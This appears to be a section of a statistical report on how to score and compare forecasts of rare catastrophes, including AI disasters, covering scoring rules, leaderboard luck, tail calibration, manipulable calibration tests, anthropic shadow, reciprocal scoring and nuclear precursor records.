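Seismologists face this problem when they compare forecasts for thousands of small areas, nearly all of which will have no earthquake. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that if each forecaster uses a single probability for all areas, the only feature of the outcomes that affects the difference in their scores is the number of areas with an earthquake. They calculate an exact 95% interval for the true rate and prefer a forecast only if the whole interval favours it.

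In their example, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 areas a 0.1% probability and the other gives a third of that. When 0.1% is right, the method chooses it 21% of the time with the Brier score and 30% with the log score. When the lower forecast is right, the method chooses it about 15% of the time with either score. So 10,000 outcomes are usually too few for the method to prefer either forecast. The likelihood ratio would reach 20 to 1 in favor of the right forecast in 67% of cases if 0.1% were true, and in 57% if the lower figure were. But a tester can rely on that ratio only if no third probability is plausible.

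Which forecast counts as closer to the true rate also depends on the scoring rule. By the formula in *The problem with the Brier score*, two constant forecasts have equal expected Brier scores when the true rate is halfway between them. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, that rate is 0.55%, whereas their expected log scores are equal at 0.39%. If events happen 0.45% of the time, the forecaster who says 0.1% will eventually have the better Brier score, and the one who says 1% will have the better log score. For someone worried about catastrophes, the log score's ranking probably makes more sense, since understating this risk by a factor of 4.5 seems worse than overstating it by a factor of 2.2.

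Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, do not even assume that the forecasters' relative skill stays constant. They estimate the average score difference so far, with confidence limits that remain valid however often someone checks the results. They applied the method to 25,165 baseball games played from 2010 to 2019, comparing FiveThirtyEight's forecasts with Las Vegas betting odds. The betting odds were better on average, but the limits consistently excluded a tie only after about 10,000 games. The gap was small because baseball games are close to coin flips and both forecasters were competent.

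### Forecasters who nearly agree

The size of the disagreement between two forecasters matters as much on ordinary questions as on rare ones. MacKay shows that if their probabilities typically differ by δ, the gap between their average Brier scores over *N* questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√*N*. With a typical difference of ten percentage points and 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so luck could plausibly explain a gap of up to about 0.02. MacKay won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup tournament by 0.002, over a head of department who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and concludes that he was probably lucky.

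Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate similar numbers for AI systems that try to beat prediction-market prices. Detecting a true Brier advantage of 0.02 with 80% power takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many. The number grows with the inverse square of the advantage, so detecting an advantage of 0.003 would take about 15,500 questions.

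Each season, Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of AI forecasting bots. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat the bots by 20 points per question on the site's scale, a statistically significant margin. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports a margin of 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935, which gives no reason to rank either team above the other. Teams that tie on ordinary questions may still disagree about rare events. If their probabilities differed by a factor of ten on a few hundred rare-event questions, the record could separate them quickly even though their overall averages were almost equal.

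### Picking the best of many forecasters

All these counts assume that someone chose the two forecasters before seeing any results. But people often look at a leaderboard and ask whether to trust the leader. With enough entrants, somebody will have an impressive record by luck.

In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of 100 questions. When two people competed, one whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 about three times in four. Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and so scored nearly the same, while some of the many weaker contestants happened to err toward the actual outcomes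 and scored better. The effect weakened when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. The model assumes that contestants err independently, which Aldous considers unrealistic for people who read the same evidence.

This kind of luck happens easily when events are rare. Suppose 100 questions each have a true probability of 1%, and one ends in an event. A forecaster who gives every question 1% is exactly right. If 527 others do the same, except that each picks one question at random and gives it 50%, about five of them will pick the question with the event. Each of those five will have a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1 over the forecaster who was right.

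In August 2026, Dominus tested whether the 527 ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved market questions had improved on the market price, which the benchmark shows them. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, an AI system called Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) were significantly better. But about 90 entrants may have been no better or worse than the price, and about two of those would be expected to pass the uncorrected test by chance. Dominus still takes the two results seriously because other people had publicly singled out both entrants weeks earlier, so they weren't chosen by searching the leaderboard.

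Someone without such a reason needs stronger evidence. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 527 tests, the threshold becomes 0.0095%, and neither result is close to meeting it. For a two-sided test with 80% power, the stricter threshold multiplies the number of questions needed by (3.90 + 0.84)²/(1.96 + 0.84)², or about 2.9. The superforecasters' advantage was 0.0173 on 57 questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. If their true advantage is 0.0173 and the questions are independent, confirming it would take about 110 questions in a single planned test, or about 320 after a search through 527 entrants.

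The same correction works for likelihood ratios. If *m* forecasters have no advantage over a correct benchmark, the chance that any of them ever reaches a ratio of 20*m* to 1 is at most 5%. The required evidence therefore rises from ln 20 to ln(20*m*), which grows slowly with *m*. The next table applies this to forecasts of 1% and 0.1%.

| Forecasters searched | Ratio required | Questions if 1% is right | Questions if 0.1% is right |
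|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 213 | 445 |
| 10 | 200 to 1 | 377 | 786 |
| 527 | 10,540 to 1 | 659 | 1,375 |
| 10,000 | 200,000 to 1 | 868 | 1,811 |

As before, these are the numbers of shared questions at which the expected evidence reaches the required ratio. Searching 527 forecasters instead of testing one roughly triples the number needed, and searching 10,000 roughly quadruples it.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, prove a more general result in which the number of events needed also grows slowly with the number of forecasters. With *m* honest forecasters, at most 2 ln(*m*/δ)/ε² independent events are needed for the top scorer to be within ε of the best average accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound covers the worst case and is not adjusted for how little scores vary on rare events. Forecasts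 of 1% and 0.1% differ in accuracy by only 0.000081 when one of them is right, so for 527 entrants the formula gives 2.8 billion events, while comparing the forecasts by likelihood ratio takes between 659 and 1,375.

The result also requires honest forecasts, and a prize for first place discourages them. In an example from the same paper, an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. The winner of a 2017 basketball-forecasting competition on the website Kaggle admitted to skewing his predictions. An AI developer who submits many versions of a model can get the same effect without intending it. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top performer among many AI systems may rank first because it was systematically overconfident and got lucky.

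A tester can avoid the stricter standard that a search requires by using the leaderboard only to pick a candidate, then comparing that candidate with a chosen rival on new questions. The second comparison involves a single pair named in advance, so the 20 to 1 standard is enough, however many forecasters were in the first round. For forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, the tester needs 427 to 587 new questions for an 80% chance of an answer, and must wait for all of them to resolve.

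## What scores and calibration tests cannot establish

A longer record reduces the influence of luck, but it can't correct a badly chosen test. A tester who scores the wrong cases, or looks only at calibration, may give a high score to a forecaster who knows nothing about the risk. The events themselves also limit scoring. Errors about the most extreme outcomes barely change scores, and nobody would be left to score forecasts after human extinction.

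### Scoring only the disasters

People often ask who predicted a disaster only after it has happened. If evaluators look only at cases in which a catastrophe occurred, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) introduces this problem with the case of L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed 309 people in 2009. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter, after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

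Suppose 1,000 possible disasters each have a 1% chance of happening, and ten happen. One forecaster gives every disaster a 1% chance, and another gives every disaster a 90% chance. On the ten that happened, the first forecaster's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.98 and the second's is 0.01, so the second seems far better. On all 1,000, the first forecaster's average is 0.0099 and the second's is 0.80.

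A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only on average over everything that might happen. Selecting cases by their outcome removes part of that average, so honesty no longer gives the best expected score. The same thing happens, less severely, if the tester keeps every case but gives the disasters extra weight. Suppose an event counts *w* times as much as a non-event. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* then gets the best expected Brier or log score by stating

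*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

With *w* = 100 and *p* = 1%, the best answer is about 50%. If only disasters count, the best answer is 100% for any *p* above zero.

Lerch and colleagues also simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. Their "perfect" forecaster had all the information available in advance, while an "extremist" had the same information but always forecast 2.5 too high. Over all the outcomes, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the highest 5%, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. The ranking did not reverse when the outcomes were easy to predict, so the problem is worst where forecasters have little information.

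Selecting cases by the forecasts can also let forecasters manipulate the comparison. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency that wants to compare two rainfall forecasting systems only on hours of heavy rain, meaning 20 mm or more. If the agency selects hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, the second system's developers can add an hour to the comparison by forecasting exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat the first system's forecast. If it selects only hours when the first system forecast at least 20 mm, that system's developers can avoid any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. Similarly, if a tester kept only the questions that both forecasters put below 1%, either forecaster could remove a question by saying 1.1%. Someone other than the competitors therefore has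 to choose the rare-event questions before the outcomes are known.

Weights fixed in advance avoid this problem. A tester may count a question about a pandemic five times as heavily as one about a power cut, as long as the weight is the same whether or not the event happens. For forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's deaths from AI incidents, the tester can calculate a Brier score for the chance of exceeding each possible number of deaths and give the scores for high numbers more weight. A year with few deaths still counts, and forecasters who gave large death tolls a low probability score better in it. When Lerch and colleagues weighted the scores in their simulation this way, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better.

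However, a third forecaster, who ignored current information and always gave the long-run distribution, scored 0.019, almost as well as the perfect one. Weighting restores the incentive to forecast honestly but adds no evidence about rare events. In a further simulation, the ordinary log score was much better at detecting a wrong forecast than scores weighted towards the far tail. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one based on the likelihood ratio, whose logarithm is the difference in unweighted log scores.

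### The far tail

Even when forecasters have an incentive to be honest, a score may barely distinguish a forecast that is right about the worst outcomes from one that is badly wrong about them. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this for every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. Their theorem concerns forecasts of a whole distribution, such as the number of people an AI incident will kill. One distribution has a heavier tail than another if the ratio of its probability of exceeding a threshold to the other's grows without limit as the threshold rises.

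Let *G* be the true distribution and *F* one with a heavier tail. A forecaster states a mixture *M* that gives *F* a small weight λ and *G* the rest. For any positive λ, *M* has a heavier tail than *G*, because *F* dominates far enough out. But the expected score of *M* can be made as close as one likes to that of *G* by choosing a small enough λ.

To see why, suppose outcomes came from *M*. Because the rule is proper, forecasting *M* would then score at least as well as forecasting *G*. A share λ of the outcomes would come from *F*, and on these *M* could beat *G* by at most a constant *C*, the amount by which *F* itself would beat *G*. This gain must at least offset what *M* loses to *G* on the remaining share, 1 − λ, which comes from *G*. The loss when *G* is the truth is therefore at most λ*C*/(1 − λ), which approaches zero as λ does.

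In a simplified example, the true chance that a fatal AI incident kills more than *x* people is 1/*x*. A forecaster gives 99% weight to this distribution and 1% to one in which the chance is 1/√*x*.

| Deaths exceed | True chance | Forecast chance | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 92 | 1.09 times |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 times |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times |
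| 800 million | 1 in 800 million | 1 in 2.8 million | 280 times |

The forecaster overstates the chance of losing a tenth of humanity (800 million deaths) by a factor of 280, but the forecast's expected log score is only about 0.0001 worse per incident than the true distribution's. The expected evidence against this forecast would reach 20 to 1 only after about 31,000 fatal incidents. If the forecaster put a weight of 0.1% on the heavier tail instead of 1%, that would take about two million incidents, and the forecast would still overstate the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by a factor of 29.

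*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using many scoring rules at once, so that one might catch a bad tail that another misses, gains nothing useful. Suppose some collection of rules penalized every forecast with too heavy a tail by at least a fixed amount ε on at least one rule. The inequality above would still hold for each rule, so for a mixture with λ = 0.001, *C* would have to be at least 999ε on some rule. As λ shrinks, *C* would have to grow without limit across the collection. If the heavier-tailed distribution were the truth, the worst penalty for stating the lighter one would then be infinite. Such a collection could distinguish a correct tail from an incorrect one, but it could not serve the main purpose of scoring, which is to rank forecasters who are all somewhat wrong.

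The theorem matters less for yes-or-no questions. A forecast of whether an incident will kill more than 800 million people is a single probability, with no unseen tail beyond it. Stating *q* when the true probability is *p* worsens the expected Brier score by (*p* − *q*)², which is zero only if the two are equal. The difference may be tiny, but enough questions would reveal it. Brehmer and Strokorb add that users often need only a high percentile or an average of bad outcomes, which scores can assess better than the tail's ultimate shape.

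The theorem matters more when someone cites a good record on small incidents as support for a forecast of enormous ones. In the table, questions about incidents with more than 100 deaths would almost never reveal the error at 800 million deaths. Allen and colleagues propose checking calibration among outcomes above a high threshold, but this requires some outcomes to have exceeded that threshold.

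### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Good calibration does not prove that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that someone who knows nothing about the weather can produce rain forecasts that are sure to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true".

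Hart gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing anything about the weather. The proof treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the rain. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, including any randomness in it, they could work out the probability of rain each day and state it, rounded to one of a fixed list of values. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy the opponent might use. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then implies that, because the game is finite and both sides may randomize, the forecaster has a single strategy that guarantees equally good calibration against every opponent.

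The forecaster has to randomize. If the opponent could predict the forecasts, it could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be off by at least 50 percentage points.

The guarantee is weak for short records. Hart shows that *N*³ forecasts are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*, so 1,000 forecasts guarantee an expected error of at most ten percentage points, and a million guarantee at most one point. Even a one-point error is as large as a 1% forecast itself, so this method is of little concern for a record of a few hundred rare-event questions. Forecasters can look calibrated on such questions more easily in other ways, such as by repeating the past frequency for as long as it stays stable.

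Other tests have the same weakness. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) summarises a theorem that Sandroni published in 2003. Suppose a test uses a finite record of forecasts and outcomes, and an informed forecaster is likely to pass it whatever process produces the outcomes. Then an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can also be likely to pass, whatever the outcomes, by drawing forecasts at random from a suitable distribution. Raising the pass mark doesn't help unless informed forecasters would then fail too.

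*A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) illustrates the practical consequence with a contract. Suppose a client pays an expert €1,000 for a forecast but demands €10,000 if the forecast fails a test. An informed expert has a 5% chance of failing and so expects to gain €500. If an ignorant expert can also keep the chance of failure to about 5%, the contract is just as attractive to them, and the client learns nothing from an expert's willingness to sign it.

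Olszewski and Sandroni also construct a test that an uninformed expert can't be sure of passing. The expert must give a complete theory at the start, including the probabilities they would assign after histories that never occur. Olszewski and Sandroni don't recommend the test with any confidence or claim that it would be likely to reject an uninformed expert.

Forecasters who know the true probabilities can exploit calibration tests too. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows that they can pass while hiding some of those probabilities, by reporting a group's average for every case in it. Suppose a developer knows that half of its systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident and the other half have a 1.9% chance. If it forecasts 1% for every system, it is perfectly calibrated but conceals which ones are more dangerous.

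### What defeats the manipulation

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement score. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among questions that received the same forecast. In their example, it rains every second day. One forecaster says 100% on each wet day and 0% on each dry day, and another always says 50%. Both have a calibration error of zero, but the first has a refinement score of zero and the second 0.25. A forecaster can lower the refinement score only by distinguishing wet days from dry ones.

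The developer who says 1% for every system would have an expected Brier score of 0.00990. Stating the two probabilities honestly would give 0.00982, which is better, but the difference is so small that a short record would rarely show it.

Foster and Hart also show that someone with no expertise can improve on a badly calibrated forecaster by replacing each forecast with the frequency of the event on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number. For example, if a forecaster's "1%" events have happened 3% of the time, a client can read the next 1% as 3%. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by the forecaster's whole calibration error, although the new forecasts may not be calibrated themselves. But for rare events, finding that frequency takes as many questions as testing the original forecast.

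Comparing two rival forecasters is a stronger defence. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) find that the impossibility result reverses when one of the two knows the true probabilities. Their test compares the likelihoods that the two gave to the outcomes, and they prove that it can reach any desired precision within a fixed time. An ignorant forecaster can prepare for every possible sequence of outcomes but can't reliably outscore someone who states the true probabilities. However the ignorant forecaster randomizes, the chance of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 over the informed one is at most 5%.

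*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) instead checks each expert's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts the experts give. In the rain example, the forecaster who always says 50% fails at once, because it rained on every day when the rival said 100%. The developer would also fail in the long run if a rival gave the dangerous systems 1.9%, since accidents among those systems would be nearly twice as common as the developer forecast. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do.

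Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) point out in *On Comparison Of Experts* that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test may fail to identify the informed expert if the other expert's forecasts are close to the informed one's. This failure is mild, because a client would lose little by listening to either. The assumption that one of them is informed is a more serious limitation. It may be that neither superforecasters nor AI experts know even roughly how probable an AI catastrophe is. In that case, outperforming the other group would not make a forecast of 1% trustworthy.

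Hart's strategy depends on seeing each outcome before making the next forecast, so a tester can also guard against manipulation by requiring forecasters to answer every question before any of them resolves. No random strategy can then guarantee calibration, because it cannot adapt to whether all the events happen or none do. This works best with independent questions. When outcomes are strongly related, even an informed forecaster may look badly calibrated.

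### When nobody can keep the score

Human extinction reverses the forecaster's dilemma, because people can score forecasts of it only if it doesn't happen. In the formula for outcome-weighted scores, *w* is therefore zero for extinction, so the best answer is 0% whatever the forecaster believes. The XPT superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was 200 times lower than the AI experts'. If anyone is alive to score these forecasts in 2030, the superforecasters will score better, even if the experts' figure was right.

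Past survival can mislead for the same reason. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called the resulting gap in the historical record an "anthropic shadow". Suppose 1,000 civilizations each face a 10% chance of some catastrophe in a given period, and only one in ten of those struck survives. About 100 are struck and ten of these survive, along with the 900 that escaped. Of the 910 surviving civilizations, ten have a catastrophe in their records, a rate of 1.1% instead of 10%. If nobody ever survived the catastrophe, every surviving record would be clean, whether the true rate was 0.1% or 50%.

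People disagree about whether humanity's survival is evidence of safety. Humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a century if the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and a 90% chance if it is 0.1%. On the usual view, a century of survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 2.5 to 1. Others argue that it favours neither, because anyone asking the question was bound to find that humanity had survived.

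This problem is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive. If the event kills a tenth of the people on each planet it strikes, instead of destroying nine-tenths of those planets, and each person is equally likely to be a victim, survivors would find a rate of 9.1% when the true rate was 10%. Forecasts of the catastrophe used in LEAP and the XPT, which kills a tenth of humanity, can therefore be scored in principle, but extinction forecasts need some other kind of check.

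### Scoring forecasters on one another

One candidate is reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-range questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the method. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams and ask each team to predict the median of the other's forecasts. Participants find out within days how close they came to that median, even if the question concerns an engineered pandemic 25 years away.

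Reciprocal scoring relies on the hope that forecasters who can't communicate with the other team will best predict that team's careful answer by studying the question carefully themselves. The organisers have to rule out easier strategies, such as collusion or everyone settling on a convenient number. Karger and colleagues suggest attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question, and report that reciprocal scores correlate highly with ordinary accuracy, at least in the short run. They call these scores a "silver standard" to be treated warily, and would trust them only where they are shown to reduce noise or bias or help predict real outcomes.

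The main objection is that the method rewards shared errors. If both teams believe the probability is 0.4% and the truth is 4%, a participant who predicts 0.4% scores better than one who predicts 4%.

It can also discourage people from using what only they know. Suppose public evidence points to a risk of 0.1%, while one forecaster has equally strong private evidence pointing to 10%. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale gives an honest estimate of 1%. But the members of the other team also give half their weight to the public evidence, so the forecaster should expect their median to lie halfway between 0.1% and 1% on that scale, at about 0.3%. If the other team is making the same calculation about the forecaster's team, the best prediction falls to about 0.2%. With further rounds it approaches 0.1%, where the private evidence has no effect.

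Sharing private evidence before the forecasts would reduce this second problem, but it would not correct an error in the public evidence and may spread it. Reciprocal scoring does not remove the need for resolved questions, because only outcomes can show whether people who predict one another well also predict events well.

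## Smaller harms and warning events as proxy questions

When nobody can score forecasts of a catastrophe in time, forecasters can answer proxy questions, which resolve sooner or more often and may provide evidence about the catastrophe. Some proxies concern a smaller harm of the same type, such as an epidemic that kills thousands of people instead of hundreds of millions. Others concern a precursor, an event on the path to the large harm that may not hurt anyone, such as the theft of a dangerous AI model.

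Both kinds of proxy question depend on the same process driving the small event and the large one. For a smaller harm, the factors that determine whether an event kills 50 people or 5,000 must also determine whether it kills 800 million. For a warning event, the event must usually occur on the way to the catastrophe, and the chance that it leads to the catastrophe must stay fairly stable.

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve quickly and clearly often have a doubtful connection to the long-run risk. They suggest using clusters of early-warning indicators that correlate strongly with the catastrophe but weakly with one another. These aims conflict, because if *n* indicators each have a correlation of *r* with the outcome and *s* with one another, *r*² can be at most (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)/*n*. Five indicators that are uncorrelated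 with one another can each have a correlation of at most 0.45 with the outcome. For each to reach 0.8, they must have a correlation of at least 0.55 with one another, so they partly repeat the same evidence.

### Extending a record of smaller harms

Analysts can extrapolate from smaller harms using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, large outcomes. They pick a threshold, count the events above it, measure how quickly events become rarer as size increases, and assume that this pattern continues beyond the largest event on record. The theory gives this assumption some support because, for most familiar distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, a family of curves with one parameter for scale and one for shape.

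In the simplest heavy-tailed case, if events larger than *u* happen λ times a year, events larger than *x* happen

λ(*u*/*x*)^α

times a year. The tail exponent α measures how fast the events thin out. If it is 1, events ten times as large are a tenth as common. With *k* events of sizes *x*₁ to *x*ₖ above the threshold, the standard estimate of α is *k* divided by the sum of the logarithms ln(*x*ᵢ/*u*).

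Suppose one AI-caused event a year kills at least 50 people. The next table shows, for different exponents, how often such an event would kill at least 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity.

| Tail exponent | Share of events that kill at least 5,000 | Average time between events that kill 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4% | 440 million years |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 16 million years |
| 0.86 | 1.9% | 1.6 million years |
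| 0.5 | 10% | 4,000 years |

Lowering the exponent from 1 to 0.86 makes the largest event ten times as frequent. But in a record of 100 events, it would raise the expected number of events with at least 5,000 deaths only from one to two, a difference nobody could distinguish from luck.

With 20 events and an estimated exponent of 1, the 95% interval for the true exponent runs from 0.61 to 1.48. The average time between the largest events could therefore be anywhere from 25,000 years to 49 billion years. Narrowing this range to a factor of ten in either direction requires about 200 events, each with at least 50 deaths. A lower threshold would supply more events, but they would be even less like the catastrophe. These intervals also assume that the same formula holds up to 800 million deaths, which a record of smaller events cannot confirm.

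For asteroid impacts, physics supports extrapolating from small impacts to large ones, because all asteroids follow the same laws of motion and the energy of an impact depends on the asteroid's mass and speed. At the same density and speed, an asteroid ten times as wide has a thousand times the energy. Astronomers also have direct evidence about the large sizes that matter most, because they can count large asteroids through telescopes before any of them hits the Earth, and craters on the Moon record impacts far larger than any that people have witnessed.

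AI harms have no comparable law relating small events to large ones. A driverless car crash can kill only the people in or near the car, so even a complete record of crashes would give no information about events that kill millions. A pathogen designed with an AI system's help could spread from person to person, and its death toll would depend on biology and public health. If an analyst puts both kinds of event in one data set, the exponent will depend mostly on the car crashes because they are more common, even though nearly all the catastrophic risk may come from pathogens.

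### Checking forecasts of severity

A tester can ask forecasters for a probability distribution over possible death tolls and check its upper part, instead of extrapolating the record. Allen and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated if two conditions hold at very high thresholds. Outcomes must exceed the threshold as often as forecast (occurrence), and the amounts by which they exceed it must match the forecasts (severity).

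To check severity, the tester finds each outcome's percentile within the part of its forecast above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 deaths, and a forecast gave a 10% chance of more than 50 deaths and a 2% chance of more than 500. If exactly 500 people died, the outcome is at the 80th percentile, because four-fifths of the forecast's probability above the threshold was for 500 deaths or fewer. Over many events above the threshold, these percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they bunch near 100, the forecaster has underestimated how bad the worst events are.

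A forecaster can satisfy one condition and fail the other. Someone who gives every large death toll a tenth of its correct probability will fail on occurrence but pass the severity check, because the probabilities of those tolls relative to one another are still correct. Another forecaster may be right on average about how often large events happen but wrong about which cases are most dangerous, and so underestimate how severe the events are when they occur.

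Allen and colleagues applied the checks to 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. Two methods of correcting the raw forecasts had almost the same overall accuracy. The one based on a logistic distribution scored about 1% better and appeared well calibrated overall, but it gave far too little probability to extreme rainfall. The other method used a distribution from extreme value theory and was far more reliable for heavy rain. The highest threshold, 15 mm, was near the 99.5th percentile of past rainfall, so about 400 of the observations would lie above it. That is more than the number of large AI disasters available for checking forecasts.

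With fewer events, even correcting a forecaster's known errors can be risky. Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, study a method that uses past outcomes to adjust forecasts of occurrence and severity separately. Their simulations varied the expected number of past events above the threshold from 5 to 200 and repeated each case 50 times. With about five events, the full severity correction added 11 to 15 percentage points to the average error in the predicted percentiles when forecasts were already right. It also worsened forecasts with moderate errors, but improved those with large errors. With about 20 events, it reduced moderate errors too.

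Shahroudi and Kull could avoid most of the damage by giving the correction a weight of *m*/(*m* + 50), where *m* is the number of events, much as actuaries give little weight to a short claims record. The correction then gets a weight of 9% with five events and 80% with 200. They found no number of events that is safe in every case. With 20 events, their uncertainty formula guarantees only that a full severity correction is within about 30 percentage points of the right one at every percentile, with 95% confidence. Reducing that margin to 10 points takes about 185 events.

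Twenty events also provide almost no evidence about the top 1% of the predicted tail. If the exponent is 1, one in 16 million events with more than 50 deaths would kill at least 800 million people.

### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear power has an unusually long and systematic record of precursors. In 1978 a review group advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to make more use of operating data to judge risk. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to look for events that could have led to core damage, which is deterioration of the reactor's fuel severe enough to threaten a dangerous release of radioactive material.

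The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure. Plant operators file 100 to 200 event reports a year, and a first screening removes about 85% of them. Analysts study the rest, using a computer model of the plant where necessary. If the event interrupted normal operation, as a loss of outside power does, the model estimates the probability that core damage would follow. If safety equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, it estimates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if this figure is at least one in a million. The threshold is one in 10,000 for an important precursor and one in 1,000 for a significant one.

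The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 165 event reports and ten precursors for 2024. One precursor was a faulty ventilation control in a backup-generator room at the Catawba plant, which went uncorrected for 274 days. Another was a loss of outside power at South Texas, which had a four-in-a-million chance of leading to core damage. There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years of the programme. An older NRC annual report counted 138 in the ten years it covered and listed the most recent significant precursor as one at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002.

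Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. The 74 therefore estimate that total no more precisely than about five equally serious events would, with a relative standard error of at least 46%. A simple count of AI near misses could likewise make a risk estimate look more precise than it is, since one or two of them may account for most of the danger.

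The risk assigned to each precursor also comes from a model of what would have happened next. Counting precursors shows how often the first steps towards an accident occur, but it doesn't test the model's estimate of the remaining steps. The NRC reports that component failure rates in its models generally agree with operating experience, which is expected because modellers derive the rates from that experience. Early models used expert judgement to estimate how often accident-starting events would occur, and those estimates were too high. An analyst could be accurate or even pessimistic about precursors and still underestimate the chance of an accident by leaving out a whole type of accident. The first large reactor safety study, published in 1975, gave no numerical estimate for accidents caused by earthquakes, fires or floods. A serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant that year led modellers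 to add detailed fire scenarios.

We can check the whole calculation against actual accidents. Estimates collected by the NRC from accidents worldwide range from one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years to one per 500. Its recent model-based estimates for 61 American reactors range from one per 250,000 to one per 10,000, with an average of about one per 20,000.

One of the worldwide estimates includes six cases in 15,400 reactor-years. If the models' average rate for American reactors had applied everywhere, the expected number would have been 0.77, and the chance of six or more would have been about one in 6,700. But three of the six happened at Fukushima after the same tsunami. If those three are counted as one event, the total is four, and the chance of at least four is about 0.8%. American light-water reactors have had one case, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years.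 At the same average rate, the chance of at least one is 17%, so the American record alone gives little reason to reject the models.

The NRC argues that the worldwide figures are too coarse for regulation because they lump different designs together and leave out improvements made after accidents. That is a good reason not to apply them to a particular modern plant, but it also means the accident record can hardly confirm the low estimates for current plants. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one per 20,000 reactor-years would take about 60,000 reactor-years without core damage, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

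### What the AI record contains

AI forecasters have much weaker data. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented and that incident databases often omit which tools or AI capabilities were involved. Companies also have an incentive to publicise successes more than failures. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources, which makes it hard to test a risk model even against past incidents.

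A rising number of database entries may therefore reflect more reporting instead of more harm. If 400 incidents happen every year and the share that reaches the database rises from 20% to 30%, the recorded count rises from 80 to 120. The bias also affects estimates of severity. Suppose the true tail exponent is 1, but investigators recognise AI's part in only a quarter of events with 50 deaths, half of those with 500 and all of those with 5,000. An analyst who fitted the recorded events in that range would get an exponent of about 0.7. Extrapolating from that fit would overestimate the frequency of events with 800 million deaths about fiftyfold.

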